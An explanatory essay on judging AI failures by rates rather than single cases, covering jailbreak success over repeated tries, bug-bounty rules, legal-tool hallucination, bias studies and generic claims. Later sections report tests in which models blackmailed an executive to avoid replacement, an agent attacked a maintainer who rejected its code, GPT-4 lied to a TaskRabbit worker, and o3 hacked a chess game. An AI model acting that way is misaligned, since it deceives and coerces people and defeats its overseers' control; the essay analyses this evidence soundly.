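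An attack can have the same success rate per try on two systems but very different chances of succeeding at least once in many tries. Suppose the attack always achieves two goals out of ten on the first system and never achieves the other eight, while on the second it has a 20% chance of achieving any goal on each try. The success rate per try is 20% on both. With 49 tries per goal, the share of goals achieved at least once is still 20% on the first system but more than 99.9% on the second.

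Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated Huang's experiment. When they raised the temperature, which makes replies more varied, the success rate for single tries stayed at around 20% except at the highest settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries went up. At higher temperatures, more goals had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and many of those goals succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

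Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreak techniques do better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 published techniques, with about 50 tries per goal. On a small version of Llama 2, the best technique succeeded on 88% of 160 goals, and many of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model the plain requests up to 50 times each and succeeded on 83%. If every goal had the same chance of success, a 3.5% chance per try would be enough to reach 83% within 50 tries.

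The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two groups used different judges (the programs or people that decide whether a reply counts as a success). Many of the 160 requests were also not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how often anyone could get dangerous content, even from this old model, but it is good evidence that an unsophisticated technique can reach a high success rate over many tries.

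Mistakes by the judge can distort even a fair comparison. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of successes recognised) × a + (share of failures mistaken for successes) × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems. Other researchers saw this in practice when their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful reply, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

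Repeated tries make judging errors more dangerous for existence claims too. Suppose a model never produces the harmful content, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its harmless replies as harmful, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success in 392 tries is again 98%. A tester who reports only the best reply may be reporting the judge's mistake. So the more replies a program has searched, the more important it is that a person reads the reply it selects.

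One bypass also doesn't show whether safeguards are improving. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security firm 0DIN found 11 already known techniques that worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The firm counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, both earlier models. The existence claim is true of all three models, but the counts differ more than tenfold. The 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing. A count of known techniques may also make a new model look safer than it is, since its developer could have trained it against those techniques.

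### What "hallucination-free" promises

Some commercial guarantees are universal claims, so one error can refute them. In 2023 and 2024, companies sold legal research tools with such guarantees. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and then gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a hallucination being, roughly, something the model has made up.

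Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that companies used the word "hallucination" in different senses. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations. Another meant any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis's promise could be true only in the very narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the company's tool Lexis+ AI offered a real case with a real citation. Magesh and colleagues remark that, in that sense, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be hallucination-free.

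The Wilgarten reply refutes the promise as most lawyers would understand it, but not the narrow version. An invented case would refute the narrow version too. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report by McGreel that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025. LexisNexis later said that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection.

A lawyer deciding whether to buy such a tool needs the error rate. Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the answers. They counted a reply as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals, and replies that gave no source for their main points, as incomplete.

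| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Over all questions, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often. But Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete replies that nearly half of them were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

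A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". One false answer could not refute this, because "nearly zero" allows for some, but a hallucination rate of 33% (95% interval about 27% to 40%) does. The wording also matters when a claim covers only one product. Casetext claimed that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts. An error by the Westlaw tool does not refute that claim, even though the tool came out of Thomson Reuters' purchase of Casetext.

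All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The figures are good evidence about these tools in the spring of 2024, but not much evidence about today's versions, and LexisNexis released a new one soon after the test. Any particular law firm would also have seen different rates, because more than a third of the test questions concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and about a tenth contained a deliberate mistake. The labels were not perfectly reliable either, since another person who independently labelled a sample of 48 replies agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

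### Promises that allow for a counterexample

Developers of the most capable models now tend to avoid universal claims about their safeguards. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, apparently because of a reported bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* repeated the company's claim at launch that testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and had not yet found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry had narrower bypasses, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

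The bypass behind the government's order did not refute any of this. Anthropic described it as narrow and said a demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Whether a narrow bypass justified withdrawing the model depends on how severe the possible harm was. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

A claim worded this carefully is also much weaker. "No tester has yet found" describes a past search, and it will remain true even if somebody finds a universal bypass tomorrow. Its value depends on how good the search was. "Thousands of hours" is some indication of effort, but it can't serve as a denominator because it doesn't show how many separate approaches the testers tried. The rule of three doesn't apply either, because an hour spent refining an old idea is not an independent trial. The claim is more informative than "our safeguards are strong", but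 it puts no upper limit on the chance that the next team will succeed.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding bypasses, make the claim more precise by defining success in advance. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. They could not alter the system, and the prompt had to work from a clean chat without setting off the company's moderation. These rules include most of the conditions for a valid bypass. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.

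OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for five questions instead of ten, which may make a "universal" bypass easier to achieve. A technique with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would answer all ten in one run only 11% of the time, but all five 33% of the time. This assumes that the questions were equally hard, which outsiders can't check. A prompt that answers four of the five questions is not universal under these rules, although it could be quite dangerous, so "nobody found a universal bypass" may be true even when several people came close. OpenAI did reserve the right to pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

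Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) works in much the same way. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal technique, which participants must demonstrate on a fixed set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic sets the amount at its own discretion.

Both companies require participants in these programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement, because a published bypass would help attackers. Outsiders therefore learn of a successful bypass, or of a null result (a test that found no failure), only if the company announces it. When OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000, it did not say in its announcement whether anyone had won. The rules of a bounty are thus no evidence that a safeguard held. To provide such evidence, a company would have to publish the result, the number of participants and some account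 of what they tried.

### When one case shows the cause

A single case does not usually show what caused a failure, because the failure might have happened anyway. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose after an update might have given the same dose before it. The standard way to test a suspected cause is to compare how often the failure happens with and without it.

Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argued that some reports of side effects do not need this comparison. They accepted that doctors generally consider single reports poor evidence, and that researchers properly verify only a minority of them. But they thought a drug could be like a criminal caught in the act, against whom nobody needs further evidence. Their examples fall into four categories, in which the drug leaves a trace that other causes would not. Each category has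 a rough counterpart in software.

| Evidence in medicine | Counterpart in software | When it is convincing |
|---|---|---|
| The drug, or something the body made from it, is in the damaged tissue | A distinctive passage from one document appears in the false reply | No other likely source contains the passage |
| The injury has a location or pattern specific to the drug | A log shows which component produced the error | The developer kept complete logs |
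| A physical or chemical test demonstrates the drug's role in the damage | Engineers replay the failure with only the suspected cause removed | The replay is otherwise identical |
| The patient has an infection from an organism in the medicine | The system carries out an unusual instruction from a file it has read | The instruction appears nowhere else in the input |

Magesh and colleagues found a case of the first kind. The Westlaw tool stated an exception to a legal rule without citing a source. The same unusual wording appeared in one of the tool's search results, a Missouri decision that a higher court had overruled on that point. The match is close to conclusive evidence of where the sentence came from, but it does not establish why the citation was missing. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software wrote the text first and then left out citations to overruled cases, but they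 presented this only as a possibility because they could not see how the company had built the tool.

Replaying a failure is potentially the most powerful test. Engineers can sometimes return a program to exactly the same state, if they have saved the full input and control the random draws, whereas a doctor who stops a drug and starts it again can't do this with a patient. Suppose a chatbot's answer was 8 grams after it read a web page with a misprint. If the engineers remove the page, keep everything else the same, and get 4 grams, the page made the difference in that run.

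Outsiders usually can't replay a hosted chatbot's response exactly. If the wrong answer comes up only 10% of the time, a single new attempt without the web page will give a correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the page had nothing to do with the error. The investigator therefore has to ask the question many times with the page and many times without it, and compare the error rates.

Causes inside the model are harder still to establish from one case. The chatbot could have said 8 grams because it confuses paracetamol with another drug or because of a misprint in its training data, and the reply doesn't show which. If it does confuse the two drugs, it should also make other errors, such as listing the other drug's side effects in answers about paracetamol, and an investigator can look for those by asking more questions.

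## Systematic bias: claims that compare two rates

A claim of bias, like most claims about causes, requires comparing rates, in this case between people or groups. A system is systematically biased if the rate of some outcome differs between cases that are otherwise comparable. For example, a lender's software is biased against women if it turns down women more often than men with the same income and debts.

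A single output can't establish systematic bias because it contains no comparison. A chatbot that refuses to write a poem praising one politician may refuse for every politician. A user can request the same poem about the politician's rival, but the two results can differ by chance because the chatbot chooses its words with some randomness.

### A thousand users and two politicians

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a praise poem 10% of the time, whether the poem is about politician A or politician B. A thousand people ask for both poems, and each request is independent. The chance that it refuses A's poem and writes B's is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. The table compares this chatbot with one that is biased against B.

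| What the user sees | No bias: refuses 10% for A, 10% for B | Bias: refuses 10% for A, 20% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's poem refused | 90 users | 80 users |
| Only B's poem refused | 90 users | 180 users |
| Both refused | 10 users | 20 users |
| Both written | 810 users | 720 users |

With the unbiased chatbot, about 90 people have a genuine screenshot of unfairness to A, and about 90 others have one of unfairness to B. Supporters of each politician can therefore post dozens of real examples even though the chatbot treats the two alike. With the biased chatbot, 80 people still have screenshots showing unfairness in the direction opposite to the bias, so a counterexample doesn't refute a claim of bias either.

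One pair is weak evidence even if the user would have reported any result. The biased chatbot refuses only B's poem 18% of the time and the unbiased one 9% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who started with even odds would then think bias against B about 67% likely. But if the pair became public because one user in a thousand found it worth posting, it is hardly evidence, since somebody would almost certainly have seen such a pair with either chatbot. The useful evidence is the balance between the two kinds of one-sided refusal, which is 90 to 90 for the unbiased chatbot and 80 to 180 for the biased one.

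*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests how models treat countries in international conflicts. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 14.2% of pairs, and the smaller did so in 22.3%. No other model exceeded 2.8%. The 22.3% alone would not prove bias, because a model that rejected premises at random about 13% of the time, whatever the country, would produce the same figure. However, the test also included control pairs, and on those the two Qwen models scored much like the others. Random rejections should have affected the control pairs too, so the countries probably made a difference.

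### The Apple Card and comparable cases

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar gap with his wife's limit. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that decided on applications, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

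These complaints compared husbands with wives, but spouses are comparable applicants only if their credit records are alike. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

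This is strong evidence against the claim that the bank systematically offered women less than men with similar credit records. It would be stronger if the department's account of the regression gave an estimate of any remaining difference and its margin of error. The result also depends on treating people with equal credit records as comparable. If credit scoring itself puts women at a disadvantage, comparing women and men with equal scores will miss it. The department acknowledged this problem, noting that women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at higher cost, and it called for reform of credit scoring.

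### Twitter's cropping and the size of a difference

A complaint can also be right about the direction of a bias but wrong about its size. In September 2020, Twitter users posted images of a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person together, and the site's automatic previews showed the light-skinned one. The software gave each point in an image a saliency score, an estimate of how much people would look at it, and usually centred the preview on the highest-scoring point.

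One user remarked that a single example could not establish a systematic difference, and another ran 92 trials with photographs from a research collection. In those trials, the software favoured Black faces on a plain white background. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then ran a much larger test for Twitter. They used 2,788 photographs of celebrities in four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men). For each combination of two groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs, placed the photographs side by side, and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point.

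The software favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. When it had to choose between a white woman and a Black man, where both preferences favour the woman, it chose her 63.5% of the time. Equal treatment, in the sense researchers call demographic parity, would be 50%. The complaint was correct that a racial difference existed, but the examples made it look almost like a fixed rule. Even in this combination, screenshots of more than a third of the pairs would have shown the software choosing the Black man.

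The examples looked so extreme partly because the preview shows only the face with the higher saliency score, even if the two scores are nearly equal. Everyone who uploads the same image gets the same preview, so trying it again doesn't show how close the scores were.

The one-percentage-point margin of error on the 63.5% covers only the random drawing of pairs from this collection. The collection had only 213 white women, so each appeared about 47 times in the 10,000 pairs, and the margin for photographs in general must be wider. Layout also affected the results. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that pale skin stood out against the dark backgrounds of most photographs, which would also fit the opposite result on white backgrounds, but they considered this explanation speculative.

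Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found at most three in each group where the crop missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey. A sample that small could reveal only a large difference between women and men. The researchers still recommended that Twitter drop this kind of cropping, because they thought equal rates could not capture everything that makes a crop demeaning.

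### Political bias in chatbots

Complaints about political bias usually come with a screenshot of one answer, and AI companies have begun to respond by citing rates. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated from a sample of real conversations that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias.

The denominator of OpenAI's rate includes every reply, and most people are not asking about politics. OpenAI attributed the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of political replies were biased. At a billion replies a day, the same rate would mean 100,000 biased replies daily, so OpenAI's figure is compatible with many genuine screenshots of bias.

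A more serious objection is that OpenAI chose both the definition and the judge. Its definition covers five faults:

- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side without a request to do so
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing political questions without good reason

The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, which applied the company's instructions. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that a close reading of the research does not match the company's talk of objectivity. The definition of a fault also applies to each reply separately, so if ChatGPT wrote slightly warmer poems about A than about B, every poem might pass.

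OpenAI did compare responses in a separate test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The models were least objective on emotionally charged liberal questions. In its own political tests, Anthropic gives the model matched requests and checks whether it responds to them differently. This is closer to a comparison of rates, although Anthropic, like OpenAI, is testing its own product.

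Outsiders have since made their own measurements. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models, which had to answer in 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) attributes the method to researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. The percentages below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

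| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

All these percentages fit a total of 30 questions. If that was the total, GPT-5.5 gave 24 answers that were only left-leaning and one that was only right-leaning. Flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 650,000 tries. Grok's split was 12 to 10, and coin flips would be at least that uneven 83% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 leaned left on these questions, but hardly any evidence that Grok did, although the headlines included Grok. The 30-word limit may have pushed models into taking sides, but Gemini fit both sides into nearly every answer.

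The Post's 80% is a share of answers to contested political questions, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of all replies from earlier models, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The reporter's judgement is also open to challenge, but a Stanford study gives some support to the direction of the result. Both Republicans and Democrats in the study perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models (Harrison, 2025).

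*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a larger study in which six models carried out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues. Researchers classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared them with the positions of the parties in that autumn's election. No party clearly benefited, and most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT, the most one-sided model in the Post's test, stood out here for writing mostly neutral and balanced texts. Grok differed markedly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

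The two studies used different tasks, countries and answer lengths, and the political center in Sweden may well be to the left of the center in the US. Each result could be right for the questions that produced it. Anyone claiming that "GPT is politically biased" therefore needs to state which uses the claim covers, as well as make a comparison.

### One act or a pattern in discrimination law

US employment law has separate claims for a single act of discrimination and for a general pattern. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from refusing to hire "any individual" because of race or sex, among other grounds. One refusal can therefore break the law, even if the employer treats everybody else well. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. The government can also sue an employer over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States*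 (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must then prove that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure", rather than a set of isolated or sporadic acts.

The government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance jobs. Of the company's 2,919 white drivers, 62% had such jobs, compared with 7% of its 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers. The company objected that the government's population statistics did not show how many local people were qualified for trucking work. This did little to weaken the comparison between drivers, because all of them already drove for the company.

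The government also presented testimony about more than 40 incidents. In one, a personnel officer told Feliberto Trujillo, a dock worker in Denver, that he had one strike against him: "You're a Chicano". Such testimony made an innocent explanation for the difference in rates much less likely, though it could not establish the rates themselves. The Court wrote that the witnesses "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". It also rejected the company's argument that statistics alone can never prove a pattern.

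An employee can win a single disparate treatment case without any rates because the employee has to prove the reason for one decision. Trujillo had heard the reason from the personnel officer. A user whose poem the chatbot refused is in a weaker position, since the refusal might have been chance and any explanation the chatbot offers is just more generated text.

Twitter's cropping is closer to what the law calls disparate impact, in which a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a business necessity. No proof of motive is required. A difference in outcomes between groups is central to such a claim, so one cropped photograph would be very little evidence for it.

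The absence of a pattern does not prove that every individual decision was fair, either. In *Cooper v. Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employees could still sue over their own treatment after a court had found no general pattern of discrimination. New York's investigators used the regression but also had Goldman Sachs explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department of discrimination.

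### When one piece of evidence shows the rule

One piece of evidence can prove systematic bias if it shows the rule behind the decisions. For example, a genuine memo instructing recruiters to reject all women is enough to prove a discriminatory policy without counting rejections, because the instruction covers every applicant.

In February 2025 users found such a rule in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

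A chatbot can invent a system prompt when a user asks for one, so a screenshot alone might not have been enough. But xAI lets users inspect Grok's prompts, and Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. The instruction protected two named people and nobody else. A system prompt comes before every conversation, so the unequal treatment was part of the system for as long as the instruction was in place, and establishing this didn't require comparing replies.

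How much the instruction changed Grok's replies is a separate question about rates. The Swedish site etn.se reproduced an output in which Grok quoted the instruction but still gave "Elon Musk" as its draft answer, so the model evidently did not always follow the rule. A rule about one topic also does not establish a general slant in Musk's favour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had often expressed political opinions contrary to his, including on immigration.

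In December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, asked ChatGPT for a short program that would decide from race and gender whether somebody would make a good scientist. The program accepted only white men, according to The Story Exchange. It is a discriminatory rule that gives the same result every time it runs, but ChatGPT did not use that rule to produce its own answers. The program was one sample of ChatGPT's output, in reply to a request that already made race and gender the criteria.

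Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis warned in their essay *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* that repeating such experiments might produce the same result, a correct one, or a different wrong one. A reporter for The Intercept (2022) saw this variation with a similar request, for code to identify air travellers who posed a security risk. One version raised the risk score of travellers from Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and North Korea. Another left out North Korea and added Iran and Yemen. Sometimes ChatGPT refused because such a program would be discriminatory, then wrote it when the reporter asked again.

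Piantadosi's example still proved that ChatGPT could produce racist and sexist code and that OpenAI's safeguards had let it through. Three countries appeared in both of the reporter's lists, and Piantadosi had posted several other biased programs, so there was good reason to suspect a tendency. Measuring that tendency would have required many requests for similar programs, including some requests that did not mention race or gender, and a count of how often the programs favoured each group.

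## Typical behaviour: how often, among which uses

People who have seen a few failures and want to describe what AI systems usually do often write a generic statement, such as "chatbots make things up" or "chatbots blackmail people". Such statements don't give a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* illustrates this with the sentence "ravens are black", which doesn't answer the question of how many ravens are black, as "most of them" would.

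### What people accept and what they infer

Most people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although only about 1 mosquito in 100 carries it. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though every duck that lays eggs is female. In experiments, adults rejected "Canadians are right-handed" despite knowing that most Canadians are. So no single percentage can be the threshold for accepting a generic statement. The philosopher Leslie (2012) concludes that people's judgement also depends on the property, for example whether it is dangerous, striking or characteristic of the kind.

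*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* raises the possibility that people evolved to generalise quickly from harmful cases, because failing to avoid something harmful is usually worse than avoiding something harmless. If that is right, a few dramatic reports would be enough for many readers to accept the claim "chatbots blackmail people".

*Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) compares the evidence people need to accept a generic statement with what they infer from it. Participants read sentences about unfamiliar kinds, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". They judged the sentence true at a wide range of percentages, even when only 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers, but they took the same sentence to mean that nearly all lorches had them. Participants also accepted generic statements more readily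 when the property was dangerous or distinctive.

A journalist who knows that a chatbot invents something in 10% of its replies could in good faith write "this chatbot makes things up", and readers could conclude that it does so in nearly every reply.

*The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments. Danger made generic statements more acceptable, but earlier work may have overestimated the effect. Participants also endorsed some standard linguistics examples less than expected. The gap between evidence and inference doesn't depend on danger, though, since it also appears with harmless properties such as purple feathers.

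In *Generics in science communication*, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generic statements less credible than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more credible than laypeople did. This is a reason for care when a chatbot summarises research.

Two generic statements that seem to conflict can both be acceptable. When Magesh and colleagues tested the legal research tool Lexis+ AI, it hallucinated on 17% of questions and answered 65% accurately. One lawyer could say "it makes things up" and another "it gives accurate answers" while agreeing on both figures.

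### Blackmail in a test and in real use

A percentage can mislead as much as a generic statement if readers don't know which uses it covers. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers for "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour in pursuit of a goal by AI agents (models that can act on their own, for example by sending email). *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario. A model working inside a fictional company learns from internal emails that the company is about to replace it, and that the person behind the decision is having an extramarital affair. The model can accept being replaced or threaten to expose the affair.

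Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs of this scenario, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan's headline gives the condition as "when their goals or existence is threatened", which covers far more situations than Anthropic tested. It would also include a company replacing a model that knows no secrets, or one that can object to a manager.

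Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer alternatives, such as raising the problem with users. In a more extreme scenario, most models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

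To get from the test to real use, one would need to know how often real situations resemble the test. If s is the share of real uses that do, then

rate in real use = s × (rate in situations like the test) + (1 − s) × (rate in all other situations)

Suppose s is one in a million. At a 96% blackmail rate, these situations add 0.96 cases per million uses, and at 79% they add 0.79. The difference between the models hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about s, which could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The test also does not measure the second term.

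*AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that critics underestimate how strange real deployments are. People use odd prompting techniques, and the software around a model can contain peculiar design choices and bugs. This is a good reason not to treat s as zero, but estimating s would require a survey of how companies set up their agents.

Something similar has happened at least once outside a test. According to Anthropic (2026), after a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. So an agent can attempt coercion in real use, but to estimate how often agents do this, we would also need to count the rejections after which nothing happened. Anthropic describes its own simulations from the summer of 2026, which include newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude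 Opus 4.8, as a deliberate search for serious misbehaviour, so they don't provide that count either.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cybersecurity challenge. This is a rate under test conditions, because the institute had disabled the developers' safety filters, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

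### Apes, anecdotes and proofs of possibility

A year earlier, researchers at the same institute had criticised how their field uses such evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes with research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

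The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive things their animals did. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Without a record of her other signs, nobody could tell how often such a combination would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

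Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in a story about GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. OpenAI did not publish the prompts and transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

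A percentage can still mislead if researchers count the wrong thing. One study reported that models often cheated at chess by hacking the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and a model might make one simply because it plays badly.

Critics of the blackmail study accept that it shows models can behave unethically. They object that the researchers closed off the model's other ways of reaching its goal and put it under strong pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would do this in a less contrived setting.

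Defenders of such tests reply that red teaming is often meant only to refute a universal claim, such as "the model always follows its developer's rules". They accept that estimating how likely a model is to misbehave requires controls, because it is easy to get nearly any behaviour by asking for it. Researchers who showed a model hiding insider trading from its manager, for example, called their single case an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

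Summerfield and colleagues answer that even a worst case has to be repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls can show which. This objection is fair for the TaskRabbit story but weak against the blackmail study, where several models resorted to blackmail in most runs. The study does prove that models can blackmail, as its defenders say, but that does not justify treating 96% as a forecast for real companies.

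Researchers would learn more by changing the scenario one feature at a time than by arguing about whether it is realistic. They could keep the emails but remove the threat of replacement, or give the model a manager it could object to. Comparing the blackmail rates of these versions would show which features matter. A company could then check which of those features its own agents are likely to encounter.

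### From a small percentage to a large number of people

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by measuring real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, gives the number of weekly users as more than 800 million. The conversion is a multiplication:

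0.15% of 800 million = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare, and Çelebi emphasises that more than a million people have them each week. Both are correct. The percentage is useful for judging how typical such conversations are, and the number of people for deciding how much help to provide. The rows can't be added up because some users appear in more than one, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to almost 3 million.

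The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its detection system wrongly flagged 0.07% of users, OpenAI would report a 0.07% rate of psychosis or mania even if nobody had either.

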